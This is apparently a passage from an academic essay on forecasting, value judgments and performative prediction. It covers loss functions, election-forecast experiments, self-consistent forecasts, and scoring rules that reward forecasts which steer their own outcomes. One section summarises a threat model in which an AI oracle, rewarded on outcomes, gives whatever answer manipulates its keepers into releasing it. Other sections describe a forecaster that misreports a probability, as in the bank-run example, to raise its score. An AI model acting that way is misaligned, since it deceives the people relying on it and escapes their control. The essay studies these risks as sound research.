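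Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that a scientist can avoid these value judgments by claiming less. She can give a range when she cannot defend a single figure, or make the finding conditional, for example by saying that a certain amount of exposure is safe if small doses are harmless. Betz's example of good practice is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The IPCC uses fixed terms for ranges of probability, so that "likely" means 66% to 100% and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%.

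Critics reply that careful wording is a choice too. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* contends that the IPCC still has to translate its findings. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, reaches a similar conclusion about scientific advisers in general, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate. Imagine a scientist whose evidence supports a probability between 60% and 70%. Ministers will react differently to "likely" and to "about as likely as not". Betz would advise her to write "60% to 70%" and avoid both terms. But if her report has to use the standard vocabulary, she needs some reason to choose one term, and the harm from each possible mistake is an obvious one.

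### The dispute over climate models

The philosopher Eric Winsberg extended the argument to the models themselves. Parker reconstructs Winsberg's case in four steps in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*.

Climate scientists estimate the probability of 2 to 3 degrees of warming, for example, from the spread of results across many models. That spread depends on past choices about which physical processes to include in the models and how to represent them. Evidence often doesn't settle those choices, so social values influence them. Modellers might work hardest on surface temperature because people care about it, or prefer a representation of rainfall that errs on the side of predicting drought. Nobody can remove the effect afterwards, because hundreds of choices by different people over decades interact in ways no one can trace. *Communicating Uncertainty to Policymakers*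 describes the result as an imprint of values in the "nooks and crannies" of climate science.

Parker accepts that some influence of this kind may be unavoidable but thinks Winsberg exaggerates it. A team often adds one process to its model before another because it already has the computer code, or because its members are experts on clouds. These reasons are practical and need not reflect any view about whose losses matter.

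She also objects that exact probabilities of future warming are too precise, because scientists don't know enough to defend 0.38 over 0.37. The IPCC gave coarser estimates in 2007, when it judged it likely that warming would fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of the leading models. For an average of 3 degrees, that range runs from 1.8 to 4.8. If modelers had made a slightly different choice about clouds twenty years earlier, an exact probability would change, but the IPCC would probably still judge the range "likely".

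Rudner's original point still applies to coarse estimates. A range is uncertain too, and a scientist who publishes one has judged that the remaining doubt is small enough to leave out. Parker describes a 2009 climate study whose report advised users to rely on its probabilities between the 10% and 90% levels, while acknowledging that the study had left out some significant sources of uncertainty.

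Much of this argument does not apply to daily weather forecasts. Suppose some forgotten modelling choice makes a model forecast a 30% chance of rain on days when it rains 40% of the time. Within a year or two, forecasters will see the gap in their records and can correct it without knowing which choice caused it. Nobody can make that correction for the climate of 2100 or a once-a-century dam failure. Winsberg's last step, that no one can undo the effect of the choices, is therefore much more convincing for outcomes that are rare or far in the future.

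### What the loss decides

When engineers train a model, they write at least one of these choices as an explicit formula, called the loss. Suppose tomorrow has a 70% chance of no rain, a 20% chance of 10 mm and a 10% chance of 50 mm, and the model has to output a single number. The best number depends on the loss.

Squared error favours the mean, which is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 7 mm. Absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, favours the median, the value that the rain is as likely to fall below as above. Since more than half of the probability sits on no rain at all, the median is 0 mm. Engineers can also train a model to forecast a chosen percentile, with a loss that charges different prices for forecasting too little and too much:

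$$\ell_\tau(f, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - f) & \text{if } y \ge f \\ (1-\tau)\,(f - y) & \text{if } y < f \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, $y$ is the rain that falls, and $\tau$ is the percentile written as a fraction. For the 95th percentile, $\tau$ is 0.95, so each millimetre of rain above the forecast adds 0.95 to the loss and each millimetre below it adds 0.05. The table gives the average loss for four possible forecasts, with the lowest in each column in bold.

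| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | 95th-percentile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 270 | **7** | 6.65 |
| 7 mm | **221** | 9.8 | 4.90 |
| 10 mm | 230 | 11 | 4.15 |
| 50 mm | 2,070 | 43 | **2.15** |

All three winning forecasts come from the same beliefs about the weather, and each is correct for the loss function used to score it, but they can lead to different decisions. A reservoir manager adding up the inflow from many such days wants the 7 mm forecast, although it will never rain exactly 7 mm. A family that reads 0 mm will hold the wedding outdoors, while a town that reads 50 mm will clear its drains.

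Setting $\tau$ at 0.95 means judging that forecasting a millimetre too little is 19 times as bad as forecasting a millimetre too much. In this example, the best forecast is 0 mm for ratios up to 7 to 3, 10 mm from there up to 9 to 1, and 50 mm for higher ratios. The forecast therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be, as Rudner's argument holds. An engineer who picks squared error out of habit still makes such a judgment, because she treats too much and too little as equally bad, and one error of 10 mm as equal to a hundred errors of 1 mm.

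The obvious remedy, which Jeffrey recommended, is to report probabilities. If the model reports 70%, 20% and 10%, the manager, the family and the town can each work out the number they need. Any strictly proper scoring rule gives the model its best expected score for exactly those probabilities, so the engineer's choice of loss no longer seems to matter.

The choice of scoring rule would not matter if the model were perfect, but real models make mistakes, and proper scoring rules differ in which mistakes they penalize most. Suppose half of all days carry a 2% chance of a flood and the other half a 50% chance. Model A gives 0.1% on the first kind of day and is exactly right on the second. Model B is exactly right on the first and gives 60% on the second. On the days when a model errs, the Brier score adds an expected penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability,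 which is about 0.0004 for A and 0.01 for B, so A scores better. The logarithmic score adds about 0.041 for A and 0.020 for B, so B scores better. Choosing between the two rules therefore means deciding whether it is worse to understate a 2% risk twentyfold or to overstate a 50% risk by ten percentage points. Full distributions let users apply their own values to the forecast, but they do not remove the developer's judgment about which errors are most important to avoid.

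### How people read a probability

Users also have to understand the distribution. Readers of the 1997 Red River outlook mistook a figure close to the median for a maximum. Elections have provided a more controlled test, because a forecaster can present the same polls as either a share of the vote or a chance of winning, and the two look very different. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in a blog post, *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). A candidate at 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, has an 84% chance of winning, though newspapers used to call such a race a statistical dead heat.

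In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an invented Senate race. The projection gave the preferred candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning, or both. People who were told that the candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. Those given the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote, which would be a landslide. They were also more certain about who would win.

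Giving people more information did not fully solve this problem. Adding a margin of error made no difference to their answers. Among people who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave nearly that same number when asked to estimate the vote share. Showing both numbers cut this to 2.1%, but people who saw both were less accurate about the chance of winning than people who saw only that chance.

In the second experiment, which tested behaviour, Westwood and colleagues gave 1,171 people $15 each and had them play five rounds of an election game. Voting cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won or lost $2 if it didn't. Before each decision, they saw a vote share and a chance of winning, both assigned at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the chance of winning was 20 points from even, and by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2) when it was 40 points from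 even. The researchers detected no effect of the vote share, but this is weak evidence that there was none, since its estimated coefficient was nearly as large as the one for the chance of winning (0.13 against 0.17) and much less precise.

The forecaster Nate Silver objected that people in the first experiment were underconfident, not overconfident. He was right about their estimates of the candidate's chance of winning. People who were told the chance was 87% put it at only 69.9% on average, and Pew Research Center noted that the study does not show voters overestimating a candidate's chances. But the same people overestimated the margin of victory, and someone who expects a landslide has a reason not to vote.

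The evidence on turnout is less settled. According to Gelman's post, Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that chances of winning produce more extreme beliefs than margins do, across six studies with 2,995 people. But in a comment on the post, Urminsky reported no significant effect on voting intentions in four studies with a total of 854 people ($p$ = 0.13). According to a reply defending the first paper, about 93% of that paper's own survey respondents had said they would vote, which leaves little room to detect a drop, and only the game made voting cost something. Gelman was unsure whether the effect could swing an election.

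The players who stopped voting may also not have made a mistake. Westwood and colleagues calculate that a vote in the game paid for itself only if it had more than a 25% chance of being decisive, which is true only when the race is very close to even. A player who saw a forecast of 90% and kept her dollar usually made the choice that earned her more. The forecast changed what she did, and may have done so by informing her.

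### Choosing a forecast for its effect

On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives, because its live model produced biased estimates from partial counts. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on a betting market followed it past 50% and that US government bond yields jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Human modelling choices produced the 60% figure, and it influenced the markets, but this was not steering by the definitions used so far, because nobody had selected the figure to move the bond market.

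Many of the choices in this debate affect the people who use forecasts without being made to influence them. A climate team that adds a process to its model because it already has the code changes what governments later read, but it did not choose the process to affect what governments do. ECMWF's engineers weighted the errors in AIFS so that most quantities counted about equally. This will suit some users better than others, but it does not mean the engineers were trying to change anyone's plans.

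Other choices do steer decisions. Suppose a town's drainage department asks how much rain it should be ready for, and an engineer responds by training a model on the 95th-percentile loss and labelling the output as a 95th percentile. The department gets a true answer to its question. But if she publishes the same 50 mm as "expected rain" because she thinks the town should spend more on drains, she has chosen the forecast for its effect. Winsberg's modellers, if they prefer one representation of rainfall because a missed drought would be worse than a false alarm, fall between these cases. They let the consequences influence the result, and a reader who takes it for a neutral probability will not know that.

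In each case a person does the steering, and training only fits the model to old rainfall records. So Rudner's argument gives no reason to think that training itself turns a predictor into a planner, but it does give a reason to scrutinize whoever sets the loss. He wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgments, and publishing the loss makes that fairly easy. A town that disagrees with a ratio of 19 to 1 can see the number and ask for a different one.

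## The argument that published forecasts change what they forecast

Past records are a less dependable guide to people's behavior than to rainfall, because people can react to a published forecast. If a forecast of an easy win keeps some of a candidate's supporters at home, past elections without such a forecast no longer show how this one will go.

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because publishing a forecast changes what it forecasts. One of his examples was a chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will go to Dover to catch him, so Holmes should get off at a station on the way. But Moriarty can work that out too, in which case Holmes should perhaps stay on to Dover, and the reasoning never ends. Any prediction of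 where Holmes will get off gives him a reason to get off somewhere else.

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief becomes true because people act on it, as when a rumour that a sound bank will fail makes its depositors take their money out. A self-defeating forecast, by contrast, makes its own outcome less likely, as when a forecast of an easy win keeps supporters at home. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that both kinds make it hard to test a theory by its predictions, since events can confirm a false prediction and contradict a correct one.

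### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Two papers from 1954 showed that a public forecast can be right even when people react to it. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with elections, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with market prices.

Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but her share falls by half a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, because some supporters decide that she doesn't need them. If a forecaster publishes 55%, she gets 52.5%. If the forecaster publishes 52.5% instead, she gets 53.75%, so that forecast is wrong too. But a forecast of 53.3% lowers her share by about 1.7 points, to 53.3%. This forecast is self-consistent, and mathematicians call it a fixed point. The 55% is a *counterfactual forecast*, a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it.

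Both papers used a theorem from topology to prove that such a forecast exists, but for a single number a simpler argument will do. Let $P$ be the published share of the vote and $R(P)$ the share that the candidate gets after people have read it. On a graph, draw the curve $R(P)$ and the diagonal line where the outcome equals the forecast. If the forecast is 0%, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, so the curve starts on or above the line. If the forecast is 100%, the outcome can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below the line. A curve with no jumps must therefore meet the line somewhere, and at that point

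$$R(P^*) = P^*$$

Votes come in whole numbers, so a real reaction curve moves in steps, and the proof doesn't strictly apply to it. This matters little if one extra vote in the forecast never changes the result by more than one vote, because some forecast will then be within one vote of the actual result. Large jumps are a more serious problem. For example, no published probability that Holmes will go to Dover can be correct if he reads it and gets off early whenever it is 50% or more, but goes to Dover whenever it is less.

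Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know how people would react to every possible forecast, including how many would believe it. In the election example, if only half as many supporters believe the forecast, each additional point in the forecast lowers the candidate's vote by a quarter of a point, and the self-consistent forecast becomes 54%. Palacio-Vera also describes a 1964 extension of Grunberg and Modigliani's model to farm prices. In that model, the price settles if the public forecast is perfect, but never settles if the forecast is slightly off and farmers believe it even in part.

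Grunberg and Modigliani were more optimistic. They concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is working out what would happen if nobody heard the forecast, which private forecasters must do too. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, qualified this with a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

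### When several forecasts would be correct

The curve can also meet the line more than once. Imagine that a town asks its residents to pay into a levee fund, and that people join only if they expect enough of their neighbours to join. Let the share who join after a forecast of $P$ be

$$R(P) = 3P^2 - 2P^3$$

Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would all be exactly right, but after a forecast of 0% the town has no levee.

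Suppose the forecaster starts with 60%, and each year publishes the share who joined the year before. In the first year 64.8% join, then 71.6%, then 80.3%, and the figure keeps rising toward 100%. If she had started with 40%, it would have fallen to 35.2%, then 28.4%, and eventually to zero. Her first forecast determines whether the town gets its levee, even if it came from a careless survey and she never thought about the levee. In that case her forecast greatly influences the outcome, but she isn't steering. She would have been steering if she had picked 60% over 40% because she wanted the levee.

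Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and the residents in the levee example are trackers. He finds that when a group contains enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can make a correct public forecast even if she could not have made a correct private one. The limit is then her credibility. This case seems more worrying for anyone who hopes accuracy will keep forecasters honest, because trackers can make a forecast come true even if the forecaster had no good evidence for it.

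### Models that change their own data

The 1954 papers proved that self-consistent forecasts exist but gave no efficient way to find them. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, studied retraining a model whenever its forecasts go wrong, as many organisations already do. They call $D(\theta)$, the distribution of data that arises under a given model, the *distribution map*. It varies with the model because, in performative prediction, the published forecast changes the distribution of the outcome it forecasts.

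Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of model that could count as the best one:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $Z$ is one case, with its known features and its outcome, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. The model $\theta_{PS}$ is *performatively stable*, meaning it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. The model $\theta_{PO}$ is *performatively optimal*, meaning it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that its own use produces. It may achieve this by making the world easier to predict.

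Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. To make it less abstract, let heads mean that a borrower repays, and let $X$ be +1 if she has a steady job and −1 if she doesn't. The model's forecast of heads is $\frac12 + \theta X$. The true chance is

$$\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$$

where $\mu$ is the effect of the job itself. The last term is the effect of the forecast, perhaps because the bank offers better terms to borrowers with good forecasts, and $\varepsilon$ sets how strong it is. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the best model simply has $\theta = \mu$.

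Take a borrower with $X = +1$, and write $m = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$ for the amount by which her true chance exceeds one half. The expected squared error of the forecast is the unavoidable part, $\frac14 - m^2$, plus the squared gap between forecast and truth, $(\theta - m)^2$, which adds up to

$$\tfrac14 + \theta^2 - 2\theta m$$

When the bank retrains on existing records, $m$ is already fixed, and the best choice is $\theta = m$. A stable model must therefore satisfy $\theta = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$, which gives

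$$\theta_{PS} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}$$

To find the optimal model, $m$ has to vary with $\theta$. Substituting $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$ for $m$ turns the expected error into $\frac14 + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2 - 2\mu\theta$, which is lowest at

$$\theta_{PO} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the numbers are as follows.

| Model | Forecast | True chance | Expected squared error |
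|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before any forecasts | 60% | 63% | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | **0.2250** |

The stable forecast is correct, and the optimal one exaggerates by 7.5 points. The exaggeration adds 0.0056 to the expected error, but it also moves the borrower's chance further from 50%, which makes her easier to predict and lowers the expected error by 0.0102. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a truthful forecast would score best if forecasts had no effect on the outcome. Because the forecast does have an effect here, an overstatement scores best. If the reaction runs the other way, with $\varepsilon = -0.3$, the best forecast is an understatement, 56.3% when the true chance is 58.1%.

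### When retraining settles down

The bank can reach the stable model without knowing $\varepsilon$ by retraining on the results of each forecast. If its first model, fitted to old data, forecasts 60%, the next three forecasts are 63%, 63.9% and 64.2%. Each round removes 70% of the remaining gap to 64.3%.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. One condition is that a small change in the model causes only a limited change in the data. They measure the change in the data by the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of probability, multiplied by the distance it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other. This distance may be at most $\varepsilon$ times the change in the parameters. A second number, $\gamma$, describes how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and a third, $\beta$, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change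 as the data or the parameters change. If $G(\theta)$ is the model that results from retraining on the data produced by $\theta$, then

$$\lVert G(\theta) - G(\theta') \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

When $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining brings any two models closer together, so repeated retraining converges to a single stable model wherever it starts. The condition rules out cases like the levee fund, where raising a forecast near 50% by one point brings in about another 1.5% of residents.

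If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, describes how some US school districts use predicted chances of graduating to decide which pupils get extra help. A hypothetical school gives a tutor to every pupil whose predicted chance is below 50%, and has a group of similar pupils who will all graduate with a tutor and all fail without one. If the model gives them a low chance, they get tutors and graduate. The school then retrains the model, which gives the next year's group a high chance, so that group gets no tutors and fails. Retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever, for the same reason that no single forecast could be right about Holmes.

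*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gets around such jumps by choosing forecasts at random. Its procedure keeps a running total of past errors and picks each new forecast so that errors on similar cases cancel out. The final predictor picks one of the earlier forecasting rules at random each time. Its remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, and the proof holds however people react to a forecast. A forecaster could deal with Holmes by publishing 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half. He would go to Dover half the time, so her forecasts would be about right on average. This is a slightly disappointing answer to Morgenstern, because anyone who kept separate records for the two numbers would find that Holmes always went to Dover after a forecast of 49.9% and never after a forecast of 50%.

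### Stable models can do badly

When the forecasts have little effect, a stable model is usually close to an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

However, this limit can be too loose to be informative. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available. In a simple version, the model is a number $\theta$ from −1 to 1, the outcome $z$ is $0.75\theta$, and the loss is $\frac12\theta^2 - \theta z$. Retraining sets $\theta$ equal to the last outcome, so a model that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and so on toward 0. But when the model's effect on $z$ is included, the loss is $-0.25\theta^2$, which is highest at 0. Every round of retraining therefore makes the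 result worse, even though it finds the best model for the data it has.

The result depends on an unusual loss, though. Adding $\frac12 z^2$ to it gives half the squared error, $\frac12(\theta - z)^2$. On a fixed dataset, the extra term doesn't change which model has the lowest loss, because no model can change $z$. Here the models do change $z$, and under squared error the stable value of 0 is the best choice because it has no error. Miller and colleagues therefore show that retraining can end at the worst point by a measure somebody might care about, but their example doesn't show that it ends with inaccurate forecasts.

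Perdomo's 2025 paper gives an example that does use squared error. Suppose an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely when it is above 50%. No single forecast can then match the event's actual probability. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a number barely above it is right on average, and if the two numbers are close enough, she also passes every test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. Yet her expected squared error is about 0.25, the same as for forecasting 50% on a fair coin flip, and her forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. If she always forecast 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and her expected squared error would be 0.01.

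The paper takes this as a sign that calibration is too weak a goal, and that a good predictor should actively steer the data. That follows if the goal is low error, but a reader who wants to make her own decisions might reasonably prefer the forecaster who says 50%. In this imaginary world, events mostly follow the forecast, so a forecaster who always says 0% gets an excellent score by making the event very rare. If the event were a factory opening in a poor town, that forecaster would score well because the forecast had kept the factory from opening.

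### Influence that nothing selected

Each round of ordinary retraining fits the model to data that already exist, so it lowers only the learning term of the risk. A candidate that would make borrowers easier to predict has no advantage over one that wouldn't, which means retraining isn't a search for the optimal model. In the coin example, retraining ends at 64.3%. That forecast makes the borrower's chance of repaying 4.3 points higher than it would be without any forecast, but neither the bank nor the training procedure selected it for that effect.

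The theory strongly supports the claim that a model trained only to match data can change what people do, but it gives no evidence that such a model tries to. Perdomo and colleagues' definitions don't include a motive, and their proofs apply equally to a simple formula with one adjustable number.

Retraining is not enough to find the optimal model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data from that model's own use, while checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would have done on the data its own use would have produced. Developers can try many models on real people, or they can build a mathematical description of how people react and use it to find the model with the lowest loss. Either way, they select a model partly for its effect on the outcome, which is steering, even if they only want a smaller error.

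A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by forecasting something narrower. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could predict the chance of default separately for each interest rate. This is a scenario projection, like the heatwave deaths with and without cooling centres, and it stays correct whichever rate the bank picks. They consider it harder to deal with people who change their own records to suit the model. If a model of student success counts the books in a pupil's home, her family may buy books that nobody reads, and the number of books then stops being a useful predictor of her success. Predicting default separately for each interest rate wouldn't stop borrowers from changing their records in the same way.

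By the end of 2025 this had become a sizeable field, and Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works. They report a disagreement, which Khosrowi set out, over what developers should do when they know about a forecast's influence. On an "appraisal" view, the influence can be good and developers may welcome it. On a "mitigation" view, they should model people's reactions and correct the forecast for them. Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory, because welcoming influence may let values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility, while correcting for it may give up real benefits. The levee fund shows a further difficulty for mitigation, since a forecaster who corrects for the residents' reactions finds that forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would each be right, and she has to choose between them on some ground other than accuracy.

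## The argument that rewarding accuracy can reward steering

If the forecast is the chance that a given resident will pay into the levee fund, the three correct forecasts are 0%, 50% and 100%. A forecaster that chose its forecast to get the best score would have a reason to avoid 50%, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. The other two have no penalty, because everybody does exactly as predicted. The score gives this forecaster no reason to prefer a town with a levee to a town without one.

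Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from the fact that an oracle can affect the world only through its answers. If its reward depends on how those answers turn out, and it can foresee how readers will react, it will give whichever answer leads to the most reward, true or not. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle has unlimited intelligence, at least one possible answer would lead its keepers to release it, and getting out brings the highest reward. The oracle then gives that answer, whatever the question was. They concede that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people this way, but they chose these assumptions because a design that is safe in the hardest case should be safe in easier ones.

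In a milder version of the argument, without escape, a forecaster can lower its penalty by making the world easier to predict instead of learning more about it, as with the levee fund. In Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, people argue over whether a machine that learns only by reducing its prediction error will start making predictions that come true because somebody reads them.

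A forecaster that chose its reports this way would be a planner whose utility $U$ is its own score. It would be steering even if every forecast it published turned out to be correct.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example that can be worked through by hand. A newspaper publishes an AI system's probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is $p$, the chance of a run becomes

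$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so those three forecasts are self-consistent. After any other forecast, the chance of a run differs from the published number. For example, publishing 50% makes the chance 47.6%, and publishing 70% makes it 71.8%.

The quadratic score is 1 minus twice the Brier penalty, so a higher score is better.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected score |
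|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| **100%** | **94.6%** | **0.892** |

The highest-scoring report is 100%, which overstates the danger by 5.4 points and very probably ruins the bank. The forecaster could have published 10%, which would have been correct, and the bank would probably have survived. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same score, since the rule measures only how well the forecast matches what happens. A report of 100% scores higher than a report of 0% because these readers' behaviour comes closer to matching a forecast of certain ruin than one of certain safety. With slightly different readers, the highest-scoring report could have been near zero.

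Plain retraining gives a different result. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and sets each new forecast to the share of them that suffered runs after the last one. If it starts at 50%, the next forecasts are 47.6%, 44.6% and 41.0%, and they keep falling toward 10%. If it starts at 70%, the next forecasts are 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and they keep rising toward 90%. A forecast of exactly 60% would not change, but a small deviation from it grows by about 22% each round. Retraining never reaches 100%, and whether the share of banks suffering runs moves toward 10% or 90% depends on whether the first forecast was below or above 60%.

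### How often the best report is dishonest

It would be reasonable to suspect that someone had to search for such an awkward reaction curve. A little calculus shows otherwise. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for publishing $p$ is $f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2$. At the best report, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of this penalty is zero, which gives

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

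The left-hand side is the error in the report. On the right, $f'(p)$ is the slope of the reaction curve, or how many points the chance rises for each extra point in the forecast. The best report can therefore be accurate only if it is exactly 50% or the slope at that point is zero. The slope is zero everywhere for a hurricane's track. For the borrower in the earlier coin example, it was 0.3, so the best forecast, 75%, was off by 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points.

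Oesterheld and colleagues prove two general versions. The first is that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction curve makes that probability the only self-consistent forecast, even though another forecast scores better. Their proof uses readers whose reactions move the chance of the event almost as much as the forecast moves. For example, if the chance is always nine-tenths of the published figure plus 7 percentage points, only 70% is self-consistent, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. Publishing 100% makes the chance 97% and cuts the expected penalty to 0.03.

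The second result is that if the reaction curve is drawn at random from a suitably smooth range of curves, the probability is zero that the best report is both self-consistent and strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't apply to storms, where the slope is known to be exactly zero, because its conditions exclude distributions that put positive probability on any exact value or slope. Where people react even slightly, a slope of exactly zero would be a coincidence.

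Forecasts that are almost never exactly honest could still be very close to it, so the size of the error matters. By the formula above, the error is at most half the slope. If ten extra points in a forecast move the outcome by one point, the best report is at most 5 points off. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 randomly generated linear reactions. The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, roughly the result of moving seven points of probability from one outcome to another. A cautious reader could accept errors of that size in many decisions. The bank example is more worrying because a 5-point error comes with a choice between two very different futures.

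Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion with two simple models of how people react. In the *drift* model, the chance moves part of the way toward the forecast $\hat p$:

$$\phi_1(\hat p) = \alpha \hat p + (1-\alpha)\,p$$

Here $p$ is the chance of the event before anyone publishes a forecast, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the forecast's influence. With $p$ at 70% and $\alpha$ at 0.25, the best report under the quadratic rule is 80%, which raises the true chance to 72.5%. In the *reversion* model, a confident forecast pulls the chance back toward 50%, as when a forecast of near-certain victory keeps a candidate's voters at home. The forecaster then scores best by reporting a chance closer to 50% than its actual estimate.

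Chan counts a report as honest if it equals $p$, the chance before any influence, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues count it as honest if it is correct after publication. The two standards agree in the drift model but can differ widely in the reversion model. For example, if $p$ is 90%, publishing 90% is honest by Chan's standard but lowers the chance to 64.4%.

### Changing the score

For a forecast with two possible outcomes, a different scoring rule can almost remove the problem. Each proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex curve $G(p)$, the expected score of a forecaster who reports $p$ when $p$ is true. The general form of the error formula is

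$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

where $G'$ is the slope of that curve and $G''$ its curvature. The slope measures how much the forecaster gains by making the event more likely, and the curvature how much it loses by misreporting. If $G'(p) = e^{Kp}$, the ratio is $1/K$ for every $p$, so a large enough $K$ makes the error as small as anyone likes. The developer needs to know only an upper limit on how strongly people react.

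The drawback is that the penalty for the same error varies greatly with the true probability. Suppose raising the forecast by one percentage point never moves the true probability by more than half a point, and the developer will tolerate an error of one point. That requires $K = 50$. A small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could sensibly pay a human expert this way, and that a model trained on such a score might be much worse at predicting probabilities near one-half. They also prove that every rule that guarantees small errors has some version of this defect.

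The repaired rule also has another problem, which is that it still rewards some honest forecasts more than others. The bank's forecaster would do best near 90% under the exponential rule above, and near 10% under its mirror image. Whoever chose between the two rules would, perhaps without noticing, be choosing whether the bank was likely to fail.

With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can achieve the same result. A forecast over three outcomes can move in more than one direction, and no rule can make the penalty for misreporting large enough, relative to the gains from influence, in every direction at once. Some error therefore remains. When people react only weakly to the forecast, the smallest error a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the strength of their reaction. This limit is severe because even a question such as which of five parties will win, or which of a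 dozen neighbourhoods a river will flood, has more than two possible answers.

Chan tries adding a fine. An auditor investigates after some forecasts, and the expected fine grows with the gap between the report and the honest probability. In the drift example, if the expected fine equals the square of that gap, the best report falls from 80% to 73.3%. A fine ten times as large lowers it to 70.5%. The best report never quite reaches 70%, because the squared fine for a tiny exaggeration is smaller than the gain from it.

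Honest reporting is the forecaster's best strategy if it gets a flat fee and only the fine depends on what it reports. But then the auditor has to know the honest probability, which is what people wanted the forecaster to provide. It is also unclear how to fine an algorithm, as Chan acknowledges.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

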